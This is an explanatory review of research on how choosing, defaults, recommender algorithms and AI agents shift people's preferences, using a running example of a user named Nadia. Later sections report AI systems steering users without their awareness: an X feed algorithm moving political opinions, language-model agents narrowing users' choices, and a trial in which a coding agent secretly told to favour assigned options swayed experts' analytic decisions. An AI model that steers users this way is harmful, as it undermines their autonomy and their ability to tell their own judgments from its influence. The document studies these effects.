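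Chen and Risen also showed the problem in real participants. They asked 80 people to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it, without knowing in advance that they would choose. A later choice can't affect an earlier ranking, but the people who chose after both rankings still had a spread of 1.75 places. Those who chose before the second ranking had a spread of 2.20, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

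In a second experiment, the 100 participants knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). If it is real, choosing affected liking, but about half of the apparent effect came from the method.

*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be recovered. This does little to restore confidence in the older studies, because the art-print experiments found the false spread without relying on the theorem.

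### Experiments that avoid the flaw

One solution is to measure the spread among people who choose last and subtract it, as Chen and Risen did. Another is to make sure that the choice reveals nothing about the person's tastes. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes an experiment of this second kind by Sharot and colleagues. Participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen actually showed nonsense strings of letters, so their picks could not reflect what they liked. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked. When a computer made the picks instead, the ratings didn't change.

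The comparison condition in these experiments most closely resembles using a delegate. If Nadia knows that her assistant chose the mountains, she may not get the boost in liking that comes from believing she chose them herself. An assistant that asks her to approve each booking might then shift her tastes more than one that books without asking, even though approval is supposed to protect her. But one experiment is limited evidence for this, and Izuma and Murayama point out that its main effect was significant only by a lenient, one-sided test.

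Pooling the studies that dealt with the flaw gives firmer evidence that choices change preferences. Researchers usually express the size of such effects as Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations, with 0.2 conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Izuma and Murayama combined four results from these studies and obtained 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of traditional studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later pooled 43 such studies covering 2,191 people. They estimated an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and found no evidence that unpublished null results explained the effect.

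Choosing seems to change how people rate things, by about two-thirds as much as the older studies suggested. Alós-Ferrer and Granic doubt that this matters for economic decisions. They object that studies of the effect mostly asked for ratings rather than later choices, used hypothetical or poorly described options, and often deceived participants about what they had chosen.

Their own experiment used small lotteries for real money. One offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Participants first chose between each target lottery and another that was plainly better or worse, such as one with a top prize 20 pence higher or lower. The experimenters randomly assigned the better or worse alternative, so they could control whether participants chose or rejected the target without deceiving them. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither plainly better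 nor plainly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70.

Among 586 participants, those who had earlier chosen the targets went on to pick them about as often as those who had earlier rejected them, 6.05 versus 6.02 times out of eight. If choosing creates liking, the first group should have picked them more often. The experimenters had registered their plan in advance and recruited enough people to detect a small effect.

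This result is compatible with the meta-analysis. People sacrifice nothing by taking the plainly better lottery, so they have little discomfort to resolve, and when the odds and prizes are stated, they have little to infer from their past behaviour. Alós-Ferrer and Granic limit their conclusion to decisions about risk, so it applies more to Nadia's investments than to her holidays, where she has to guess how much she will enjoy a place she has never seen.

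The explanation for the effect is also less certain than the effect. Dissonance theory has drawn support from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion and then move towards the essay's position, especially if they feel they freely agreed to write it. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024) casts doubt on whether that procedure provides robust evidence for the theory. If dissonance isn't the cause, it is harder to predict which of an assistant's users would be affected.

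### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported a more dramatic finding, which they called choice blindness. They gave people an option they had just rejected, and most of them accepted it and explained why they had chosen it. The procedure, which the team used again in a later experiment, relies on a card trick:

1. The experimenter shows the participant photographs of two faces for a few seconds and lays them face down.
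2. The participant points to the face they find more attractive.
3. On some trials, the experimenter secretly hands over the other face.
4. The participant picks up the card and explains why they preferred that face.

Some participants give detailed reasons for choosing the swapped face. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether they also come to prefer it. Each of the 40 participants saw fifteen pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. Participants noticed 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they saw their original choice again during the first ratings. After the experiment they claimed to have found something strange about a further 13%, which leaves about two-thirds of the swaps undetected.

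The participants then chose from all the pairs again, this time without swaps, and rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. The table compares pairs with and without a swap in the first round. The rating gap is the score of the face the participant chose in the first round minus the score of the face they rejected.

| Measure | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face again | 93.3% | 56.6% |
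| Rating gap just after the first choice | 1.49 | −0.35 |
| Rating gap at the end | 1.2 | 0.2 |

When participants had missed the swap, they returned to their original choice only 43.8% of the time, and otherwise chose the face they had turned down minutes earlier. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain these reversals, because the participants had first chosen the other face.

The ratings suggest a smaller change. By the end, people whose choices had been reversed rated the two faces about equally, mainly because they had raised their opinion of the one they first rejected. They may also have remembered holding that face's picture and wanted to be consistent, although rating the faces one at a time would have made this harder.

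Johansson and colleagues report that the same trick has worked with the taste of jam and the smell of tea in a supermarket, and with moral opinions on current political debates. In one study, a week before a national election, it strongly influenced how people intended to vote. This change in stated intentions doesn't show that the new attitudes lasted until people voted. People seem to notice more of the swaps when they care about the subject. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants caught between a third and a half of the swaps in moral opinions at the time, compared with 13% in the original study of faces.

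Wu adapted the procedure to the kind of judgments of AI-written text that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses and picked the better response in each. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

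In one case, a participant had to pick the better explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose one about the planet Venus, then saw the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet. The participant praised this explanation as specific and accurate.

However, only 21% of the justifications drew on the content of the swapped text. Another 34.5% matched the response the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Some people may have remembered their own choice and not bothered to complain, or assumed that the website had made an error. Wu used AI models to classify most of these answers, with some manual checking, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

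Many participants may also have had only weak preferences to begin with. Participants agreed with the existing human verdicts on the same pairs 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Wu didn't ask them to choose again, so the experiment shows how easily people overlook a false record of their choices, but not whether their preferences changed.

An AI assistant could realistically record a preference its user doesn't have. Nadia's assistant might write in her profile that she "prefers mountain holidays" because she once approved one in a hurry. If she reads and accepts the entry, she could start to explain and defend a preference she never had. This example extrapolates from experiments with faces and short texts, but it gives designers a reason to record separately what the user chose, what the user approved and what the assistant chose alone.

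### What a default changes

With a default, a person may make no choice at all. People often keep defaults, and the three common explanations are that they read the default as a recommendation, that they find it easier to leave alone, and that they feel they already own it and dislike giving it up.

Suppose Nadia still likes beaches at 0.6 and mountains at 0.5, and her assistant has made a provisional booking for the mountains that she can change. Each explanation can add the equivalent of 0.15 in favour of the mountains, which is enough for her to keep the booking.

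| Explanation | Where the extra 0.15 comes from | What would return her to beaches |
|---|---|---|
| Implied recommendation | She assumes the assistant had a good reason for its pick | Learning that it had none |
| Ease | Changing the booking is a nuisance | A switch that takes one click |
| Ownership | The trip already feels like hers | Cancelling it before asking her again |

In the earlier rule for taking decisions back, an implied recommendation raises her estimate of *g*, and ease works through *c*. Ownership is harder to classify because it makes her value this particular trip more, which looks like a change of taste, but she may not like mountains in general any more than before.

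An experiment that only counts how many people keep the default can't separate these explanations or show that anyone likes the default more. For example, changing the default on an organ donation form can greatly increase the number of donors. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, attribute this to inertia and the mental effort of changing the default. The increase alone doesn't show that the form made anyone more eager to donate.

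Of the studies above, the holiday experiment comes closest to testing whether a default changes how much people like an option. People's ratings did not change when the computer picked for them, which is slight evidence against the idea that a default changes tastes merely because someone else selected it.

A default could still change tastes indirectly, by giving people experience of something they would not have picked. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe the mere exposure effect, a well-replicated tendency for people to develop a preference for things just because they have encountered them. Going to the mountains could affect Nadia this way even if she doesn't believe she chose them. When an assistant acts alone, exposure therefore seems a more likely cause of changed tastes than any of the three proposed reasons people keep defaults.

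### When a system predicts what someone will like

Many recommender systems show users a prediction of how much they will enjoy an item. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues found that showing people false predictions moved their own ratings towards those predictions.

Suppose Nadia would normally give a film three stars. Her assistant predicts that she will give it four and a half, and she gives it three and a half. She may have enjoyed the film more because she expected to. She may also have been unsure how to rate it and started from the assistant's prediction. Only in the first case would her experience have changed, and even that might not alter her taste in films.

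The error matters in either case if the assistant learns from her ratings, which overstate how much she likes such films and partly reflect its own mistake. It will recommend more of them, and its predictions will look more accurate than they are. Ratings she gave while seeing its predictions would also be a poor baseline for judging whether delegation had changed her tastes.

Later experiments asked people how much they would pay. This is a better measure than a rating if they may really have to spend the money, because an inflated answer could then cost them. But people who are unsure what a song or film is worth to them can still use a displayed number as a starting point for a price. A more direct test would hide the predictions, wait some weeks and see which films people picked for themselves.

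### Months, years and the wish to decide

Most of these effects appeared within a single session. Another team led by Sharot asked people to rate the items again three years later, and the results might suggest that choosing has very long-lasting effects. Izuma and Murayama give two reasons for caution. The comparison choices were made three years after the others, so they may have been more or less consistent with people's tastes for reasons unrelated to the first choice. Sharot's team also didn't report a significant difference between the two conditions after three years, although they had found one at the start.

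The stakes were also small. Participants stood to gain a poster, a cinema ticket or a few pounds, and someone who rates two faces almost equally has little reason to resist a nudge towards either. Nadia might hold more firmly to a preference about where to spend two weeks and much of her savings. But her assistant can make hundreds of selections over several years, while an experimenter usually gets a dozen or so. Small effects might accumulate or level off after the first few selections, and single-session experiments can't show which.

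None of the experiments described here measured whether people wanted to decide. Participants had to make the choices they were given, and nobody asked whether they would rather have left those choices to someone else. The blind-choice result is some evidence that deciding can make people like the outcome more, since participants came to like the destinations they thought they had picked more, but not the ones the computer picked. If the same is true of real holidays, Nadia would enjoy a trip slightly less if her assistant picked it than if she picked the same trip herself, which would give her a small reason to take the decision back. We still wouldn't know whether three years of not choosing would make her care less about choosing.

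## Field experiments on recommender systems

Researchers study how a recommender system influences choices over weeks or months by changing what randomly chosen people see in an app they already use. They then compare those people with others whose app stayed the same. The most informative recent experiment of this kind concerns political posts.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X, formerly Twitter, offers its users two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In the algorithmic feed, X selects and orders the posts, adding some from accounts the user doesn't follow and hiding others. Someone who uses the algorithmic feed therefore leaves much of the choice of sources to X.

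*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested how X's algorithmic and chronological feeds affect political views. Without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 76% were already on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% were on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

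This design let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. The first row of the table gives an average score out of 100, and the other rows give percentages of participants.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
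|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). Both estimates are imprecise. An index combining all the study's questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is a small effect. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, although the sample was too small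 to compare groups of users reliably.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported, how much more warmly they felt towards one party than the other (affective polarisation), or how satisfied they were with life. In its summary, the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

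Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these political views. Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the team had expected the algorithm to have some effect, but not one so clearly in one direction. In the table, the three groups that had used the algorithm at some point gave similar answers on Zelensky, between 40.2% and 41.0%, while the group that stayed on the chronological feed was lower, at 33.4%.

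Political opinions are only partly tastes. How someone ranks policy issues is close to a taste, but their view of the Trump investigations also depends on their factual beliefs. The algorithm also changed the information people received. Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, posts from political activists 27% more often and conservative posts 20% more often. Some participants may simply have learned different things about the same events.

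In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever attracts attention, which in this setting happened to be more conservative content. If he is right, X could have changed users' attitudes without intending to, by pursuing engagement, as in the formal models.

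### Changed settings or changed wants

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase in people following political activists came entirely from conservative activists. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feed still contained posts from accounts that the algorithm might have introduced to them.

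The researchers could check part of this explanation because some participants had installed a browser extension that recorded both feeds. Posts from conservative accounts made up a larger share of the chronological feed for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. The difference was 9 percentage points, an increase of 60%. Switching back would not have restored the feed these users had in July. But only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the experiment, so this evidence is weaker than the survey results.

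Suppose Nadia has a chronological news feed and follows 20 accounts, two of them about mountains. If all accounts post equally often, mountain posts make up 10% of her feed. She switches to an algorithmic feed for two months and follows five more mountain accounts that it shows her. When she switches back, 7 of her 25 accounts are about mountains, and mountain posts make up 28% of her feed. Her tastes may not have changed at all, even though the share of mountain posts has almost tripled.

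An effect that outlasts the algorithm may therefore persist in Nadia's account or in Nadia herself. If it persists only in her account, restoring her old list of 20 should return her reading, and eventually her opinions, to roughly where they would have been. If her wants have changed, she will look for the mountain accounts again. Both can happen at once, since Nadia chose to follow those five accounts and presumably liked something about them. But a single idle tap is weak evidence of a lasting taste, and she may never have reviewed the list since.

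In the rule about taking decisions back, leftover settings add to *c*, the difficulty of resuming, because Nadia has to find and undo them. A designer could reduce that difficulty with a button that restores the account to an earlier date. If her tastes have changed, that affects *g*, the delegate's advantage, and the button would not help.

An AI assistant would leave behind more than a list of accounts. After three years of using one, Nadia might have a written profile, a loyalty card for a chain of mountain hotels, several newsletters and a standing instruction to book anything under a certain price. If she switched the assistant off for a month and still went to the mountains, these might explain her choice. A researcher would have to clear them before testing whether her tastes had changed.

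The X experiment can't separate the two kinds of persistence. None of its participants switched the algorithm on and then off again during the seven weeks, so the asymmetry comes from comparing two different groups of users. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about the experiment, claims that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, which is more than the design can show. A better test would move people from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back, then restore the original list of accounts for a random half of them. If only the people whose lists weren't restored kept their new opinions, the persistence would come from the settings.

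The two groups of users also differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, since it isn't the default. They were slightly older, used X more often and were more likely to have a college education (63% compared with 56%). Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as autonomy and desire for control, could still contribute to it.

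Those traits are close to *v*, the value a person places on deciding. If people with a high *v* react more strongly to an algorithm that selects for them, the effect of switching it on may differ for people who accepted the default without thinking about it. The experiment also doesn't show whether *v* itself changed. The researchers paid participants to stay on their assigned feed, so staying revealed little about which feed they preferred. Comparing which feeds the randomly assigned groups chose after the payments stopped would have given some evidence.

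### What experiments that remove an algorithm can miss

Earlier experiments had suggested that feed algorithms don't affect political attitudes. The best known is by Guess and colleagues (2023), who worked with Meta to study Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. As Gauthier and colleagues describe it, Guess's team replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some users. This substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

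That result agrees with what happened when X users switched their algorithm off. The result doesn't show that the algorithm never had an effect, because the participants had already been using it. The invented scores below, for an opinion measured from 0 to 100, show why. In each case, the person's opinion would have been 50 if they had never used the algorithm.

| What the algorithm does | Never used it | Still using it | Recently switched it off | Result of a removal study |
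|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Raises the score only while it is on | 50 | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| Raises the score, and the rise lasts | 50 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

A removal study compares people who still use the algorithm with people who have recently switched it off. If the two groups don't differ, that is evidence against an effect that disappears as soon as the algorithm is switched off, but the algorithm could still have a lasting effect or none at all. To distinguish between those two possibilities, researchers need people who have not yet used the algorithm, who are hard to find on a platform where it is the default. Even the users with chronological feeds in the X experiment may have used the algorithm in earlier years.

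The lasting effect in the bottom row could again reflect a change in the account or in the person. Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether provide some evidence about which, because they remove the followed accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance. If opinions change when people lose the content completely, continued exposure to it may have been sustaining those opinions. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because people who leave a platform also lose contact with friends there and gain free time.

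The X result does not prove that Meta's algorithm had changed people's views before 2020. The platforms differ in their owners, users and content, and X's algorithm favoured conservative posts at the time. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might leave average opinion unchanged. Quattrociocchi considers the two sets of findings complementary rather than contradictory, which seems right because the results of removing the algorithm agree.

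Experiments that introduce new recommendations avoid this problem but usually have to be short. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people slanted recommendations on a video site resembling YouTube and found that brief exposure had limited effects on political polarisation. A test this short is unlikely to detect an effect that depends on people gradually building a list of accounts. The results for polarisation were similar in the X experiment, where seven weeks of the algorithm didn't change it.

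### Songs, films and podcasts

Taste is simpler to test in entertainment than in politics, because people can like a song without believing anything in particular about the world. It is still easy to mistake a change in what people consume for a change in what they like.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online market, often called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to unfamiliar songs, rate them out of five stars and download them. Only some participants could see what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and flops and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. According to Salganik and colleagues, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible.

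A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false information about popularity. The researchers reversed the apparent popularity of songs by unknown bands and let 12,207 people listen and download. Most songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular became so, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

These experiments show that people's choices respond strongly to what they see others choosing, but not that anyone's taste in music changed. A listener with limited time may try the songs at the top of a chart first and download the ones she enjoys, without her taste changing. Music Lab also showed everyone in a group the same popularity information, while an AI assistant selects for one person. Still, Music Lab gives a reason not to treat an assistant's popularity figures as neutral facts, since an assistant that told Nadia "most travellers choose this hotel"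 could help to make it true.

An experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them, separated several steps between a recommendation and a choice. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed 1,006 users for about six months in 2021. They took the 750 unseen films that the site expected each user to like most and randomly divided them into three groups of 250:

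- films the site could recommend to the user;
- films the researchers only asked about in surveys, which brought them to the user's attention;
- films the site neither recommended nor asked about.

Because the three groups of films were equally promising for each user, the researchers could compare recommended films with films that the site might equally have recommended. In their preferred analysis, users watched 1.2% of the films in the untouched group. Drawing attention to a film raised the rate to about 1.4%, and recommending it raised the rate to about 3%. Recommendations evidently did more than remind people that a film existed.

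The surveys suggest that a change in belief is part of the explanation. Before seeing a film, users estimated how they would rate it and said how sure they were. On average, recommendations had no detectable effect on the estimates or the uncertainty. But when users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their estimate towards the site's prediction. Recommending a film also made users 4.5 percentage points more likely to open its details page, from a baseline of 1.2%, and those who opened it became more certain about the film.

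If Nadia's assistant recommends a Danish comedy, she may watch it because she now expects to enjoy it, not because her taste in comedy has changed. Her estimate of *g* rises, as it would if a well-informed friend had suggested the film. This is mostly a benefit as long as the assistant's predictions are honest. MovieLens had no films to sell, but Aridor and colleagues point out that a commercial platform could use the same influence to steer people towards more profitable products. In a revised version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues conclude that recommendations influence people more by giving them information than by bringing films to their attention, particularly among less experienced consumers.

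Beliefs can also produce what looks like a growing taste. Users felt more certain about unseen films that resembled ones they had already watched, and were more likely to watch films they felt certain about. After Nadia watches one Danish comedy, a second is a safer choice for her than a Korean thriller she knows nothing about. Over several years her viewing could narrow to Danish comedies, even though she would have liked the thrillers just as much. An assistant could reverse this narrowing by giving her good information about the alternatives, but this would not work if she had lost interest in them.

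The MovieLens experiment measured what people watched and what they expected of unseen films, so it can't show whether recommendations changed what they liked. Ratings given after watching would be an imperfect measure, because the site displays its own predictions, which can influence how people rate.

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed a larger experiment, run on Spotify. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them had a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a model picked the podcasts using their music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

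Personalised suggestions raised the average number of podcasts played by 28.9%, almost entirely because more people tried one. They also reduced the variety of categories that each listener played by 11.5%, while making listeners less similar to one another. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all of a person's listening falls into one category and rises as it spreads across more of them:

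H = −Σ *s* ln *s*

Here *s* is the share of listening in each category. Someone who divides her time equally between comedy and news has an entropy of 0.69. If she changes to 70% comedy and 30% news, it falls to 0.61, a drop of about 12%, which is similar in size to the Spotify result. But that result covers only people who played at least one podcast, and the personalised suggestions affected who those people were. When the researchers estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either set of suggestions, they still found a fall in variety.

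People with personalised suggestions also played 10.5% more podcasts from parts of the app where Spotify had not changed the recommendations, and what they played there was 3.3% less varied. This could mean that their preferences had changed, and Holtz and colleagues took it as evidence that recommendations might influence what people look for on their own. A simpler explanation may be that Spotify removed the row of suggestions once someone had played or followed a podcast, so a listener who wanted the next episode may have had to find it elsewhere in the app.

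The follow-up results cast more doubt on a lasting change of taste. Holtz and colleagues tracked the same users until mid-July and found that the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and in some cases disappeared, after the two-week experiment ended. The personalised group had followed 51% more podcasts during the experiment, but unlike on X, this was apparently not enough to sustain the differences.

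Spotify briefly withdrew the row of suggestions after the experiment, then gave the personalised version to everyone in late May. Both groups then received similar recommendations, so they could have converged even if two weeks of personalised suggestions had had a lasting effect. The early weeks of May are therefore better evidence, and the gap was already closing by then.

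## Experiments in which people adopt an AI assistant's choice as their own

Spotify's listeners still decided which podcasts to play, but an AI agent can make that decision for its user and may pick differently than the user would have. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference using the Facebook pages of 1,000 American users.

For each user, the researchers drew 50 pairs of pages that the user followed and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick one page from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their status updates. The researchers compared both agents' picks with a random pick from each pair, which also reflects the user's real interests because the user had chosen to follow both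 pages.

Both agents favoured popular pages, which made different people's selections more alike. This effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. But the personalised agent narrowed each person's range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Matz attributes the pull towards the average to language models predicting whatever is most likely to come next.

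Prediction can narrow a person's choices even when it is accurate. Suppose Nadia would choose to spend 50% of her holidays in the mountains, 30% on beaches and 20% in cities. An assistant that always books mountains matches her choice 50% of the time, while one that varies its bookings in her proportions matches it only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A developer who scores assistants by how often they match the user would prefer the first, although Nadia would not choose the mountains every time. Matz and colleagues also found signs that agents reduce the variety of choices more when they pick items one at a time than when they pick a batch. This fits the example, because an assistant that plans ten holidays together can detect that they are all the same.

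In a second experiment, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and agents then chose the same number for them. The generic agent's picks were far more mainstream than people's own. The personalised agent, which had a profile based on the person's ChatGPT history, picked less popular items than people did, but its selections covered a narrower range of topics than the generic agent's.

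These experiments measured the agents' choices, not changes in the users. Nobody had to live with the agents' picks, so the results can't show whether people would come to like a narrower selection or get bored with it. In the second experiment, ChatGPT sorted the catalogue for some participants, who then chose for themselves from all 150 items. Reassuringly, the sorting made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were, and the narrowing came from letting the agent choose.

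### A trial with professional analysts

An agent that advises leaves the final decision to its user, at least formally. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that when experts work this way, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested, and Herdağdelen is in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

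The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment. Using data about an invented farming cooperative, they had to estimate whether its advisory programme for members raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend the programme to all farms or discontinue it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

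Along the way, they had to make four decisions about the analysis. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two defensible options for each:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield relative to operating costs;
- compare farms by their level of productivity after adjusting for other differences, or by how much it changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences);
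- assess all the cooperative's farms, or only those enrolled in the programme;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

A separate coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each participant and decision. The agent had instructions, hidden from participants, to make the best honest case for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

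Choices like these can determine the conclusion even when every calculation is correct. Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per dollar rises by about 2% (1.06 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.02). If the cooperative requires an improvement of at least 3%, an analyst will recommend extending the programme if they measure yield per hectare, but not if they measure yield per dollar.

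On average, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, reports that the rate ranged by decision from 81% for which farms to assess to 92% for which measure of productivity to use.

The researchers registered four estimates of the agent's influence, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Each estimate is the percentage-point difference between what people did when the agent leaned one way and what they did when it leaned the other.

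| What the agent's lean might affect | Estimated effect | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86% describe the same result. If 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the difference is 72 points. We would see the same result if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and people made the other 28% independently, agreeing with it half the time by chance.

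The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% of participants recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, the difference was significant in a simpler analysis (*p* = 0.037), but not in the main one, which adjusted for participants' characteristics. Both analyses tested only for an effect in the expected direction, and two-sided *p*-values would be about twice as large.

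The agent could still have influenced the recommendations indirectly. By the final step, participants had their own estimates and a threshold of 3–4% to compare them with, which left less room for argument, but the agent had already influenced how they produced those estimates. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's four earlier leans predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An assistant could therefore strongly influence Nadia's choice of pension fund by persuading her to compare funds by their fees, without recommending one.

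### Who participants thought had decided

After the task, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced people who called the recommendation their own about as much as those who gave the agent more credit. Participants who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else, and nobody suspected that the agent's positions had been assigned.

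The 15% is easy to misread because the researchers asked participants for their reasons, not where those reasons came from. People often repeat a good argument they learned from a colleague without naming the colleague. Participants also remembered most of their decisions correctly and, unlike people in the choice-blindness experiments, were defending choices they had really made.

People's sense of authorship still affects whether they take decisions back. The rule *v* > *g* + *c* applies only if the principal knows the delegate has been making the decision. An analyst who thinks she chose the productivity measure herself sees no decision to take back, so her *v* has no effect, however high it is. The same could happen to Nadia if she chose every holiday herself after hearing only her assistant's case for the mountains.

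Turner concludes that surveys asking people how much they relied on AI give an incomplete picture of its influence. Users could report feeling fully in charge even when an experiment shows that their assistants determine most of what they choose.

### Persuasion or deference

The analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing. TecnoAndroid's article makes this objection, pointing out that following a sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual independence. Both options were defensible in every case, and the agent had instructions to argue honestly. Most people would call it learning if a colleague had persuaded the analysts to use difference-in-differences.

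Using the agent may also have given analysts a real advantage, which is *g* in the rule. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. Mediafax reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent, and that six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. However, the groups aren't comparable, because the people who worked without AI had less experience on average.

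Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along", though some were probably persuaded. Participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other one, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Either a good argument or deference to a system that seemed to know better could have that effect.

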